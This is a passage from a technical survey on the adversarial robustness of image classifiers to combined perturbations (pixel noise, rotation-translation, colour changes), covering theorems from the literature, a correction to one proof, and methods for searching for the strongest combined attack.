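where α is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. For $L_2$ and these budgets the answer is again 0.61, enough to cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

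Without linearity the guarantee is much weaker. An attacker can change one pixel value by slightly more than 8/255 and spread the rest of the perturbation thinly over the other 3,071. The result lies just outside both balls, yet its $L_2$ length is only 0.22. A non-linear model could fail on it while resisting every perturbation in the union. The 0.22 shrinks as images get larger, whereas the radius of the ball in the hull does not depend on the number of pixels.

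Whether trained networks behave like the linear case is an empirical question. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) conjecture that they roughly do, and base a training method called E-AT on this conjecture. E-AT alternates between $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ attacks and never uses $L_2$. Croce and Hein started with a CIFAR-10 network trained against $L_\infty$ noise and trained it for three more passes through the data. With E-AT, its robust accuracy against $L_2$ noise of size 0.5 rose from 59.8 to 68.1 percent. Training on the worst of all three norms reached 67.0 percent and took almost three times as long. This result fits the hull argument but is a weak test of it, because Croce and Hein also find that training on $L_1$ noise alone gives good $L_2$ robustness.

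Later work on several norms uses the same geometry. *RAMP* (2024) cites it when looking for the two norms, out of three, whose robustness requirements conflict most. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-$\ell_p$ Attacks* (Wang, Li and Hero, 2024) searches for good models along a path between a network trained on $L_\infty$ noise and one trained on $L_1$ noise. It states the theorem for piecewise linear classifiers in general, which is too broad unless one linear region contains both balls.

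Whether $L_2$ noise is a separate threat also depends on the budgets. Wang and colleagues test $L_2$ noise of 1, well beyond the 0.61 that their other two budgets would guarantee. *S2O* (2026) reports union accuracy at two settings, one with an $L_2$ budget of 1.5 where the hull guarantees 0.61, and one with 0.5 where it guarantees 0.31. In all of these tests, $L_2$ noise is a separate threat even to a linear model.

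### When the model is not linear

Tramèr and Boneh construct a case in which a model can resist the union fairly well, but no model can resist the affine adversary. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals the label about 97.7 percent of the time. There are also $d \geq 200$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $2y/\sqrt d$ and variance 1. Each weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but their sum is informative. The attacker may use $L_\infty$ noise of $3/\sqrt d$ or $L_1$ noise of 3.

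Their classifier returns the sign of

$$3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\,x_i$$

Without an attack, the classifier is right about 99 percent of the time. When the label is +1, the weak features contribute about 4 to the total, with a standard deviation of 2, and the strong feature $x_0$ usually contributes 3. The $L_\infty$ attacker can't flip the sign of $x_0$, but it can lower the total by 6 by shifting all the weak features. The $L_1$ attacker can flip the sign of $x_0$, which also lowers the total by 6. Pushing $x_0$ further has no effect because the classifier uses only its sign, and the remaining $L_1$ budget barely affects the weak features. The total usually stays positive under either attack, and the classifier keeps at least 65 percent accuracy against the union of the two attacks.

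The affine adversary uses two thirds of its budget for $L_\infty$ noise and one third for $L_1$ noise. The $L_1$ share is 1, just enough to set $x_0$ to zero, and the $L_\infty$ share is $2/\sqrt d$, just enough to cancel the mean of every weak feature. The result is noise with the same distribution for both labels, so every classifier scores at most 50 percent. Each pure attack used more of its budget than it needed on one source of evidence and left the other intact. By Claim 3, a linear classifier can't do better than 50 percent against the union either, so the 65 percent depends entirely on the sign function.

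Non-linearity can also make the effect of full composition larger than the sum of the separate effects. Tramèr and Boneh examined a network trained against $L_\infty$ noise of 0.3 on MNIST, where most pixels are black, and found filters that respond only to the part of a pixel's value above 0.3. For one such filter alone, noise of 0.3 raises black pixels to the threshold and produces no response. An $L_1$ attacker with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, but the first 0.3 of each has no effect, so the total response is 7. If the attacker adds the $L_\infty$ noise first, every black pixel is already at the threshold, so the whole $L_1$ budget adds to the response, which reaches 10 instead of the 7 given by the linear formula.

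### Measurements on trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh compared the two adversaries on 1,000 images for each of three networks to see how far real networks depart from the linear case. All three networks were trained the same way as their CIFAR-10 network for noise and RT. The $L_\infty$ budget on MNIST was 0.3, and the $L_1$ budget on CIFAR-10 was 2000/255, or about 7.8.

| Dataset | Perturbation types | Union accuracy (%) | Affine accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
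|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ and RT | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| MNIST | $L_\infty$ and RT | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |

They conclude that mixing two kinds of noise is no stronger than choosing one, as expected from Claim 3 for a nearly linear model. "Not much stronger" would be safer, since the drop of 3.1 points is about 31 images out of 1,000. Some of that drop may come from a more thorough search, because the mixed attack alternates between updating the two kinds of noise, and some may come from non-linearity. They left out the same pair on MNIST because the thresholds in those models hide the gradients that the attack needs.

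The drops are much larger with RT. The averaging argument fails there because rotating an image halfway does not produce the average of the original and the fully rotated image.

### Is a split budget fair?

Rowe and colleagues have a point that no real attacker has to split a budget, but the split is a good experimental control. In the four-pixel example, full composition removes 1.2 from the margin instead of 0.6. Using only $L_\infty$ noise with its budget doubled to 0.2 would also remove 1.2, so the extra damage comes from the larger total distortion and mixing contributes nothing. Comparing full composition with the union can't separate the effect of mixing from that of extra distortion. The affine adversary holds the total budget fixed, so any drop it causes must come from mixing or from a better search.

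In experiments by Jordan and colleagues, combining full budgets of noise and flow cut the network's accuracy to 9.7 percent. With half of each budget, accuracy was 28.2 percent, between the 36.1 percent for noise alone and the 24.3 percent for flow alone, and close to what a linear model would predict. For this network, most of the combined attack's effect seems to come from the larger total budget. Mixing did make the attack less visible, since the half-and-half version had an average LPIPS distance of 2.67, lower than either pure attack.

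The case for full budgets is also weaker for two kinds of additive noise than for noise and rotation, because both kinds change the same pixels and their effects add up. The composed change in the four-pixel example has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.3 and an $L_1$ size of 0.6, each three times its budget. If those budgets were set at the most noise that preserves the picture's meaning, the original label may no longer be correct for the composed image.

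## Why is noise combined with rotation so hard to resist?

In trained networks, the affine adversary gained far more from mixing noise with RT than from mixing two kinds of additive noise. Tramèr and Boneh explain the difference with a toy version of image classification that is simple enough for them to prove what a classifier can and can't do. Rowe and colleagues use nearly the same toy version to study an attacker who applies noise and RT together, each at full strength. Their proof has an algebra mistake that only matters for very small images.

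### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced the toy distribution to show that clean accuracy and robustness can conflict. Tramèr and Boneh's non-linear example used one version of it, with a label y of ±1, one strong feature $x_0$ and many weak ones. In general, an "image" has d features, which play the role of pixels, $x_0$ equals the label with probability p, and each weak feature leans towards the label by a small amount η:

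$$x_0=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The lean η is usually about $1/\sqrt d$. With d = 800, η is 0.035, so a single weak feature matches the sign of the label only 51.4 percent of the time, while the sum of all 799 weak features matches it 84 percent of the time.

The noise attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 2η, enough to move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together they point to the wrong label. The same noise hardly affects the strong feature, $x_0$, which is either +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ can have an accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this noise. For p = 0.95, a classifier that gets 99 percent of clean inputs right gets at most 19 percent right under attack. A classifier that uses only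 $x_0$ gets 95 percent right with or without the noise.

A defender who worries only about noise should therefore rely on the strong feature, $x_0$, but this reliance makes the classifier vulnerable to RT. Suppose the features lie on a grid like pixels. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing that a classifier could use, and only the position of $x_0$ matters. Both papers therefore model a rotation or shift as a rearrangement that puts $x_0$ in one of N positions, including its original one. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

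### Why one classifier can't resist both

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 concerns two kinds of noise, and its proof is the model for proving the harder result on RT. In the theorem, one attacker uses the $L_\infty$ noise above and another uses $L_1$ noise of size 2, which is enough to change $x_0$ from $y$ to $-y$.

| Image | Strong feature leans to | Weak features lean to |
|---|---|---|
| Label +1, after $L_\infty$ noise | +1 | −1 |
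| Label −1, after $L_1$ noise | +1 | −1 |

The two rows have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right on one is wrong on the other. A classifier's accuracies against the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100 percent. Their average is at most 50 percent, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair "mutually exclusive perturbations".

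RT can't change the sign of the strong feature, but it can hide that feature among the weak ones. The weak features' random variation is much larger than their average shift toward the correct label, so among 48 of them there is nearly always one that looks like a strong feature for the wrong label. The attacker swaps it with the strong feature, which then looks like another weak feature with a rather high or low value. The result is nearly the same as flipping $x_0$, so the argument from Theorem 1 still holds with a small error.

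Theorem 2 shows that for any classifier, linear or not, the average of its error rates under noise and under RT is at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$. The proof requires the strong feature to be normally distributed around y, with variance $1/\alpha^2$ where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$, instead of being exactly +1 or −1.

The error term doesn't give a value for any particular N, so Tramèr and Boneh also estimate the bound numerically for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is right at least 92 percent of the time under noise, and one that sums the features $x_0$ can't reach is right at least 95 percent of the time under RT. But no single classifier can average more than about 57.5 percent accuracy over the two attacks, so none can exceed that against their union.

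Theorem 2 is about the union adversary, which attacks each image with either noise or a rotation-translation (RT), but not both. It therefore doesn't show whether combining them does any further harm.

### Why mixing beats choosing

For two kinds of noise and a linear classifier, the affine adversary gains nothing over the union because half the budget does half the damage. An RT budget instead limits how many positions the strong feature can reach. If the best swap is with one of the first few, the attacker can shift most of the RT budget to noise without weakening the RT attack.

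Tramèr and Boneh turn this into Theorem 4, which covers linear classifiers whose weights are all positive, with the largest on $x_0$. Let D = ε‖w‖₁ be the amount that full-strength noise removes from the margin. They construct an image with a margin of 1.1D, on which the best swap is with the nearest position and also removes exactly D. For N = 49 the attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Removed by RT | Removed by noise | Margin left |
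|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, full budget | 0 | D | 0.1D |
| RT, all 49 positions | D | 0 | 0.1D |
| Mix: 2 of the 49 positions, 47/49 of the noise | D | 0.96D | −0.86D |

A mix of the two attacks succeeds on this image, although neither attack succeeds alone. The same is true of nearby images, which the distribution produces with positive probability. The affine adversary, and therefore the compositional one, is thus strictly stronger than the union for every N above 2.

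The theorem doesn't establish how much stronger the mix is, and the images in the proof could be very rare. But it identifies a mechanism that doesn't depend on a larger total budget, and explaining the measured drops under mixed noise and RT requires such a mechanism.

### No linear classifier beats a coin toss

Rowe and colleagues let the attacker use both budgets in full. Their Theorem 4.1 again uses a strong feature of exactly ±1 and assumes p ≥ 1/2, η ≥ $1/\sqrt d$, d ≥ 24, noise of 2η and N = d/8 reachable positions. Under these assumptions, no linear classifier sign(w·x) can have a robust accuracy above 50 percent against noise on top of RT. To prove this, they suppose that some linear classifier does better, take the best one, and work out in three lemmas what its weights would have to be.

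By Lemma D.2, the classifier ignores every position the strong feature can't reach. After the noise, a weak feature in such a position points to the wrong label on average, so the classifier would do better to give it a weight of zero. The printed argument, that the feature is more likely to hurt than to help, isn't quite enough. If the classifier's total is usually on the wrong side of zero, extra random variation can sometimes push it to the right side. But a classifier that beats 50 percent has a total that is usually on the right side, where extra variation does harm, so the lemma holds in the only case the proof needs.

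Lemma D.3 shows that a classifier that resists the combined attack cannot ignore any position the strong feature, $x_0$, can reach. If it did, the attacker would swap $x_0$ into that position. The classifier would then see only weak features, all reversed by the noise, and would be wrong more than half the time. The attacker needs both changes on the same image, because RT alone would leave weak features that still favor the correct label, and noise alone would leave the strong feature visible to the classifier.

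By Lemma D.4, the best classifier gives all the reachable positions the same weight. If the weights differed, the attacker would move $x_0$ to the position with the smallest weight, while the reversed weak features kept their larger weights. Lowering every weight to the smallest one would then make the classifier more accurate.

Only one candidate is left, the plain sum of the N reachable features. Moving $x_0$ among those positions doesn't change their sum, so RT has no effect on this classifier and the attacker has only noise to work with. The rest of the proof computes how often the sum has the right sign. When $x_0$ equals the label, the strong feature contributes 1 − 2η after noise and each of the N − 1 weak features contributes −η on average. The mean is

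$$1-2\eta-\eta(N-1)=1-\eta(N+1)$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{N-1}$. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the accuracy is

$$p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\eta(N+1)}{\sqrt{N-1}}\right)+(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-\eta(N+1)}{\sqrt{N-1}}\right)$$

If η(N + 1) is at least 1, neither value of Φ can exceed one half, and the accuracy can't either. That contradicts the assumption that the classifier beats 50 percent.

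### A mistake in the last step

Equation 7 of the printed proof gives the correct mean. The solution to equation 8 then has a sign error, with a minus instead of a plus in front of one η, which gives 1 − η(N + 3) instead of 1 − η(N + 1). The error makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is.

With η = $1/\sqrt d$ and N = d/8, the printed version needs d/8 + 3 ≥ $\sqrt d$. This is true for every d, and the threshold of 24 enters only because the proof relies on a ratio that starts to increase there. The correct condition is

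$$\frac d8+1\ \ge\ \sqrt d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sqrt d\ \ge\ 4+2\sqrt2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d\ \ge\ 46.6$$

(leaving aside values of d below 2). Since d/8 has to be a whole number, the smallest d that works is 48. Below that, the theorem as stated is false. The table gives the accuracy of the plain sum under noise and RT when p = 1:

| d | N | Mean of the sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
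| 24 | 3 | 0.184 | 55.2% |
| 32 | 4 | 0.116 | 52.7% |
| 40 | 5 | 0.051 | 51.0% |
| 48 | 6 | −0.010 | 49.8% |

The counterexample at d = 24 doesn't depend on a perfect strong feature. With p = 0.95 the sum still scores 53 percent.

The mistake is harmless for images of realistic size, since even an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The corrected formula also shows that the attacker needs far fewer than d/8 positions. N + 1 ≥ 1/η is enough, which means 27 positions for 784 features and η = 1/28. Shifts of up to 3 pixels give 49 positions.

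### A worked example

Take d = 800, N = 100, p = 0.95 and η = $1/\sqrt{800}$, so that the noise budget is 0.071. Here is how three linear classifiers do, in percent, if the attacker can choose the swap separately for each image:

| Classifier | Clean | Noise | RT | Noise and RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the strong feature's usual position | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all 800 features | 85 | 17 | 85 | 17 |
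| Sum of the 100 reachable features | 67 | 39 | 67 | 39 |

The 0 in the top row arises because the attacker can choose which weak feature to use. When the label is +1, the lowest of the 99 weak features within reach is typically about −2.5, and the attacker swaps it into the position the classifier reads. The sums don't depend on order, so RT doesn't change them, but noise reverses most of the features they add up. The classifier identified in the lemmas scores 39 percent, worse than always giving the same answer.

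Rowe and colleagues remark that a linear classifier can exceed 99 percent accuracy on clean data in this setting, but this requires the weak features to lean further toward the correct label than the theorem's minimum. Tsipras and colleagues get 99 percent from the weak features when this lean, η, is at least $3/\sqrt d$. In this example, the best possible combination of strong and weak features is right only about 96 percent of the time.

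In every row, the accuracy under both attacks equals the lower of the two accuracies under one, so combining the attacks adds nothing. Theorem 2 suggests that better classifiers wouldn't change this much. If the strong feature is normally distributed and N and η are as in the example, a rough calculation based on its proof limits any classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks to at most about 55 percent. Choosing between noise and RT would then already remove most of the accuracy an attacker could remove, and a combined attack could lower it only slightly further. Theorem 4.1 is therefore weak evidence that combining the attacks is what hurts accuracy. Theorem 4 is better evidence because it compares mixing the attacks with choosing between them under the same total budget.

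Combining the attacks matters more under one reading of Theorem 4.1. In the printed formulas, the attacker picks a single swap and applies it to every image. This attacker is weaker than one who picks a swap for each image, so the 50 percent limit holds for both. In the example above, a linear classifier that gives the strong feature's usual position a weight of 50 and every other position a weight of 1 scores about 70 percent under noise alone and about 70 percent under any single swap, but only 31 percent under the two together. An attacker who could choose the swap for each image wouldn't need the noise, since RT alone would bring this classifier's accuracy below 1 percent.

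### What the toy leaves out

Theorem 4.1 covers only linear classifiers, and on this distribution that restriction can make an enormous difference. A non-linear classifier could scan the reachable positions for a value very close to +1 or −1 and return its sign. Suppose there are 100 million features, N = 49 and p = 0.95, so that the noise budget is only 0.0002. The scan is right about 94 percent of the time against noise and RT combined, because a weak feature rarely lies close enough to ±1 for the noise to disguise it as the strong one. The best linear classifier manages 55 percent. (The scan stops working if N grows in proportion to d, as in Theorem 4.1, since the attacker then has plenty of weak features to disguise.)

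The same trick explains why Theorem 2 needs a normally distributed strong feature, since a value of exactly 1 would be recognisable wherever RT put it. How well the theorem carries over to photographs therefore depends on whether the evidence in a photograph blends in with its surroundings once it moves. There is reason to doubt that it does, because shifting a picture of a cat by 3 pixels moves the whole cat and keeps its ears above its eyes. A network that can find the cat in the new place has lost very little, whereas a single pixel moved in the toy distribution is hard to tell apart from the others. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data and needn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesise that current models rely on superficial statistics that share some of that distribution's properties.

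The limit on accuracy is much milder when rotation can't hide the strong feature. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) keep $x_0$ fixed, like the centre pixel of a rotating image, and let a random rotation move the weak features around it. Some weak features now lean positive and others negative, so moving them does some damage. They prove that a classifier with accuracy A under noise has an accuracy of at most (1 − A)p/(1 − p) under random rotations. For p = 0.95 and A = 0.99, that is 19 percent. But a classifier that uses only $x_0$ scores 95 percent against both, so the two goals conflict only when a defender wants accuracy above 95 percent. Under Theorem 2, the average accuracy can't get far above 50 percent.

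*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives an argument that doesn't rely on a toy distribution, though it studies colour changes instead of rotations. Small $L_p$ noise raises the loss in proportion to the size of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so a model that resists noise needs a small g. A colour change moves the image along only a few directions, so a model that resists it needs a g with no component along them. The model must also tell the classes apart, which *TaFD* expresses as a minimum slope along some direction u. If u is partly aligned with the colour directions, removing the colour component of g reduces the slope along u. The rest of g must then be larger to compensate, which makes the model more sensitive to noise.

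Under the $L_2$ norm, the shortest gradient grows by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between u and the colour directions. At 30 degrees its length doubles, and so does the damage from a small amount of noise. This conflict holds for any data that meets the assumptions, but only for small budgets. Like Theorem 2, it applies to models that must resist either attack. If an attacker uses noise and colour together, the two amounts of damage add up for small enough budgets, as they do with a linear classifier.

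None of these theorems proves the conflict for networks trained on photographs, though some recent work treats it as settled. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls mutually exclusive perturbations a "fundamental limitation" under which robustness to one attack "inevitably" degrades robustness to the other, and cites $L_p$ noise and RT as a classic example. In the paper's own measurements on CIFAR-10, which include 18 semantic attacks but not RT, training on $L_p$ noise made the network more robust to most semantic attacks, while training on most semantic attacks made it less robust to noise.

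The evidence on whether training against noise makes a network more vulnerable to RT varies by dataset. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard networks with networks trained on $L_\infty$ noise. On MNIST, the noise-trained network had 1 percent accuracy under RT, compared with 26 percent for the standard network, as the toy distribution would suggest. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network did slightly better, with 6 percent compared with 3 percent.

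## How is the strongest combination found?

The attacker has to choose the parameters of each perturbation and the order in which to apply them. A rotation and shift together have three parameters, changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast have one each, and noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Three perturbation types can be ordered in 6 ways, and six types in 720. No practical search covers every combination, so published attacks break the problem into pieces and solve each piece approximately.

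The obvious method for changes with few parameters is a grid search, which tries every combination of evenly spaced settings. It works for RT, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large. With ten settings for each of five one-parameter changes, the attacker has to test 100,000 images for each order in which the changes can be applied, and there are 120 orders. PGD needs much less computation and is the usual choice for noise. But the loss can have several peaks as an angle or a hue changes, and PGD may stop at a lower one.

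### Rotating first, then adding noise

Rowe and colleagues' method, "Worst-on-Worst", searches for the rotation and shift first and the noise second. During training, the attack tries 10 random combinations of rotation and shift, keeps the copy on which the network's output differs most from its output on the original image, and runs PGD on that copy. For evaluation, it instead tries all 300 combinations in the 12 × 5 × 5 grid and adds noise to the worst copy, using either PGD (20 steps on CIFAR-10, 40 on MNIST) or Adaptive Auto Attack, a stronger method from 2022.

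Attacking one CIFAR-10 image this way with PGD takes 300 predictions and 20 gradient steps, whereas running PGD on all 300 copies would take 6,000 gradient steps.

The saving depends on a greedy assumption, which Rowe and colleagues acknowledge: the copy that looks worst before the noise will also be the worst after it. Write m(θ) for the margin that the correct label has left after a rotation by θ, and r(θ) for the amount that noise can then remove. The attacker wants the smallest m(θ) − r(θ), but the first stage looks only for the smallest m(θ). Here is an invented example in which the two differ:

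| Rotation | Margin before noise | Removed by noise | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5° | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The two-stage attack keeps the 20-degree copy, fails to change the label and counts the image as robust, even though noise on the 5-degree copy would have changed it.

The greedy choice is safe for a linear classifier, since noise removes the same amount from its margin at every angle (ignoring the limits on pixel values). A neural network's gradient changes between images, so r(θ) can vary. The grid can also miss the worst rotation, because its angles are about 5 degrees apart.

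Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack avoids the greedy assumption. It draws random rotations and shifts, runs a noise attack on each, and keeps the worst result. It would find the 5-degree copy if one of the draws landed close enough to it. But every draw requires a full noise attack, so with the same compute the attacker can examine far fewer rotations. As a compromise, the attacker could take the ten worst copies from the grid and run PGD on each, for 200 gradient steps per image.

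### Tuning one change at a time

With five or six perturbation types, even the first stage is too big for a grid. Hsiung and colleagues use gradients for every type instead, in a method they call component-wise PGD. Let $T_k(x;\delta_k)$ be the image that type k produces from x at setting $\delta_k$, where the setting must lie between $a_k$ and $b_k$. The attack starts from a random setting and repeats

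$$\delta_k^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[a_k,b_k]}\Big(\delta_k^{t}+s_k\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k}L(f(T_k(x;\delta_k^{t})),y)\big)\Big)$$

This is ordinary PGD applied to an angle or a brightness value instead of the pixels. The step size $s_k$ is 2.5 times the width of the range, divided by twice the number of steps. For ten steps, that makes each step an eighth of the range:

| Type | Allowed range | Step |
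|---|---|---|
| Hue | −180° to 180° | 45° |
| Saturation | factor of 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | 2.5° |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | factor of 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |

Suppose the search for a rotation starts at 4 degrees and the loss keeps rising with the angle. The attack tries 6.5 degrees, then 9, then 11.5, which it clips to 10. If the loss peaks at 7 degrees instead, the search alternates between 6.5 and 9.

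Once the attack has finished with one type, it fixes that setting and passes the changed image to the next type. This is greedy too, since the attack sets the hue without considering the rotation that will follow. Hsiung and colleagues also tried tuning all the settings together. This did much worse, although in principle it could only help, because the attacker can reach the same images either way. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on $L_\infty$ noise, tuning one type at a time changed the label on 95.8 percent of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 72.0 percent when all six types were tuned together. They suggest that the joint problem is harder to optimise because it has more variables.

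Component-wise PGD with ten steps and five random starts fooled the network more often than a grid search over the five types in the table, when both used the same fixed order. This PGD attack needs 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 gradient steps.

### Learning the order

Gradient methods can't optimize an order directly because it can't change smoothly. Hsiung and colleagues therefore replace the order with a table of weights, the scheduling matrix Z, where $z_{ij}$ is the weight of type j at position i in the sequence. The matrix is doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. If all the entries are 0 or 1, the matrix describes a single order.

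The attack uses these weights to build a surrogate image. At each position, it applies every type to the current image and takes the weighted average of the results:

$$x_{\text{surr}}^{i}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_{ij}\,T_j\big(x_{\text{surr}}^{i-1};\delta_j\big),\qquad x_{\text{surr}}^{0}=x$$

After n positions, the loss on the surrogate depends smoothly on every weight, so the attack can compute its gradient and update the matrix:

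$$Z^{t}=S\Big(\exp\Big(Z^{t-1}+\frac{\partial L(f(x_{\text{surr}}),y)}{\partial Z^{t-1}}\Big)\Big)$$

The exponential makes every entry positive. S is Sinkhorn normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats this 20 times so that every row and column adds up to very nearly 1.

For example, an attack with two types, rotation and brightness, might start with all four weights at 0.5. If the gradient is 0.4 for "rotation first" and "brightness second" and zero for the other two, adding it to the weights gives 0.9 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 2.46 and 1.65, which normalise to 0.6 and 0.4, so rotating first now has more weight than rotating second.

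The last step turns the weights back into an order. The printed formula takes the largest entry in each row, but this can assign one type to two positions. In the following matrix the columns stand for hue, rotation and noise, and hue has the largest weight in both of the top rows:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.30&0.20\\0.40&0.35&0.25\\0.10&0.35&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

The Hungarian algorithm, which Hsiung and colleagues name in their text, solves this by choosing the order with the largest total weight. Here that order is hue, rotation, noise, with a total of 1.40. The attack then runs component-wise PGD in the new order. It repeats the cycle up to five times and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Without early stopping, the success rate falls by about 2 percent, presumably because later steps sometimes restore the correct label.

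The scheduling is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the best order. An average of a rotated and an unrotated picture looks like a double exposure. The attacker could never submit such an image, so its gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of real images. The update also quickly reduces the influence of earlier gradients. In the two-type example, if the next gradient were zero, the weight of 0.6 would drop to 0.55.

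### What the order is worth

Hsiung and colleagues compared scheduled orders with random ones. The table shows the accuracy of four networks, in percent. GAT-f is their own network, which they trained on combined perturbations in random order.

| Dataset | Network | Types | Random order | Scheduled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 trained on $L_\infty$ noise | all six | 10.8 | 3.7 |
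| CIFAR-10 | GAT-f | all six | 30.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 trained on $L_\infty$ noise | five, no noise | 31.5 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAT-f | five, no noise | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on $L_\infty$ noise | all six | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | GAT-f | all six | 18.5 | 11.8 |

The six-type CIFAR-10 comparison was repeated ten times from different starting points, and the difference was significant for every network (p < .001), so the gain isn't due to chance. This doesn't show whether the schedule comes close to the best of the 720 possible orders. One could test that on three types by running all six orders on every image.

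Part of the gain may come from making up for the greedy tuning. Hsiung and colleagues also ran attacks that paired noise with one other change, against an ImageNet network trained on $L_\infty$ noise. These are the percentages of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded:

| Other change | Noise last | Noise first |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Saturation | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| Rotation | 60.6 | 52.5 |
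| Brightness | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| Contrast | 58.2 | 48.8 |

Rotating first lets the attacker reach more images, at least with bilinear interpolation, which could explain the difference for rotation. This can't explain much of the difference for brightness, because adding a constant and then noise gives the same image as adding them in the reverse order, except where a pixel hits 0 or 1. The brightness gap of nearly six points therefore probably comes mostly from the search. PGD can fit the noise to the brightened image if the noise goes last, but if the noise goes first, PGD fits it to an image that the brightness change then alters.

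A random order puts noise last only one time in six, so a schedule that always put noise last and was otherwise random would already do better. Scheduling must do more than this, though, because it also helps in the five-type attack, which doesn't include noise.

### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Because an attack can miss failures, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The bound can be especially loose for compositions, where the search can go wrong at every stage. On MNIST, Rowe and colleagues tested a network trained on the union of noise and RT. Replacing PGD with Adaptive Auto Attack lowered the network's measured accuracy from 95.2 to 91.3 percent against noise alone, and from 49.2 to 22.0 percent against noise on top of RT. Both composed attacks used the same grid, so PGD was missing many more failures on the rotated digits than on the upright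 ones. The 22.0 percent is also an upper bound, because the attack still chooses greedily and can miss failures between grid points.

The six-type scores are probably also too high, because Hsiung and colleagues used plain PGD for the noise to save time. Against noise alone, PGD reduced the accuracy of their $L_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network to 53.5 percent, while AutoAttack reduced it to 49.2. A lower bound on accuracy under attack requires a proof, such as the ones that *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* computes for changes of camera angle.

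### Searching over attack algorithms

Another way to tighten the bound is to let a program assemble the attack. Mao and colleagues search over sequences of existing algorithms, each with one of eight sizes and one of eight step counts. For $L_\infty$ noise they have six algorithms plus the option of doing nothing, so a sequence of three has (8 × 8 × 7)³ possibilities, or about 90 million. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates a population of sequences, favouring those that fool the model with few gradient evaluations. The search took three GPU-days and found a sequence that reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 49.18 percent, compared with 52.09 percent for the best of 100 random sequences.

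Within a single norm ball, searching for a combination gains very little over a good fixed attack. AutoAttack left the same network with 49.25 percent accuracy, but needed about six times as many gradient evaluations. Mixing perturbation types made a far bigger difference. Two defended models for telling birds from bicycles scored close to 100 percent against image corruptions alone, rotations and shifts alone, and faint noise alone. Two fog effects followed by noise brought both models to around zero. Some of that drop must come from the heavier distortion, because Mao and colleagues set no limit on the total change to the image in this test.

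*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) extends the search to the loss function and to ways of processing the network before attacking it. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2023), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues break attacks into components and recombine them. They use four loss functions, three ways of weighting pixels by their influence on the output, three norms and four optimisers. Two other components, a random start and a change of variables that keeps pixel values in range, can each be on or off. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, all but eight of them new.

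None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. On MNIST, PGD needed a budget of 0.29 to push accuracy below 1 percent, which ranked it 49th among the 192 $L_\infty$ attacks. The best attack needed 0.22. The rankings also changed with the norm. All of these attacks use a single perturbation type, but these results matter for composed attacks that rely on PGD for their noise stage. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that even their best combination of attacks is optimal only relative to the attacks they tried.

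### Searching without gradients

In late 2025, Wang and colleagues still listed combining perturbation types into stronger attacks as a topic for future research. One newer approach comes from aviation. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) studies a system that finds a runway's corners in a camera image and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The attacker can rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and change its contrast, and succeeds if the calculated position is off by more than 1,000 metres.

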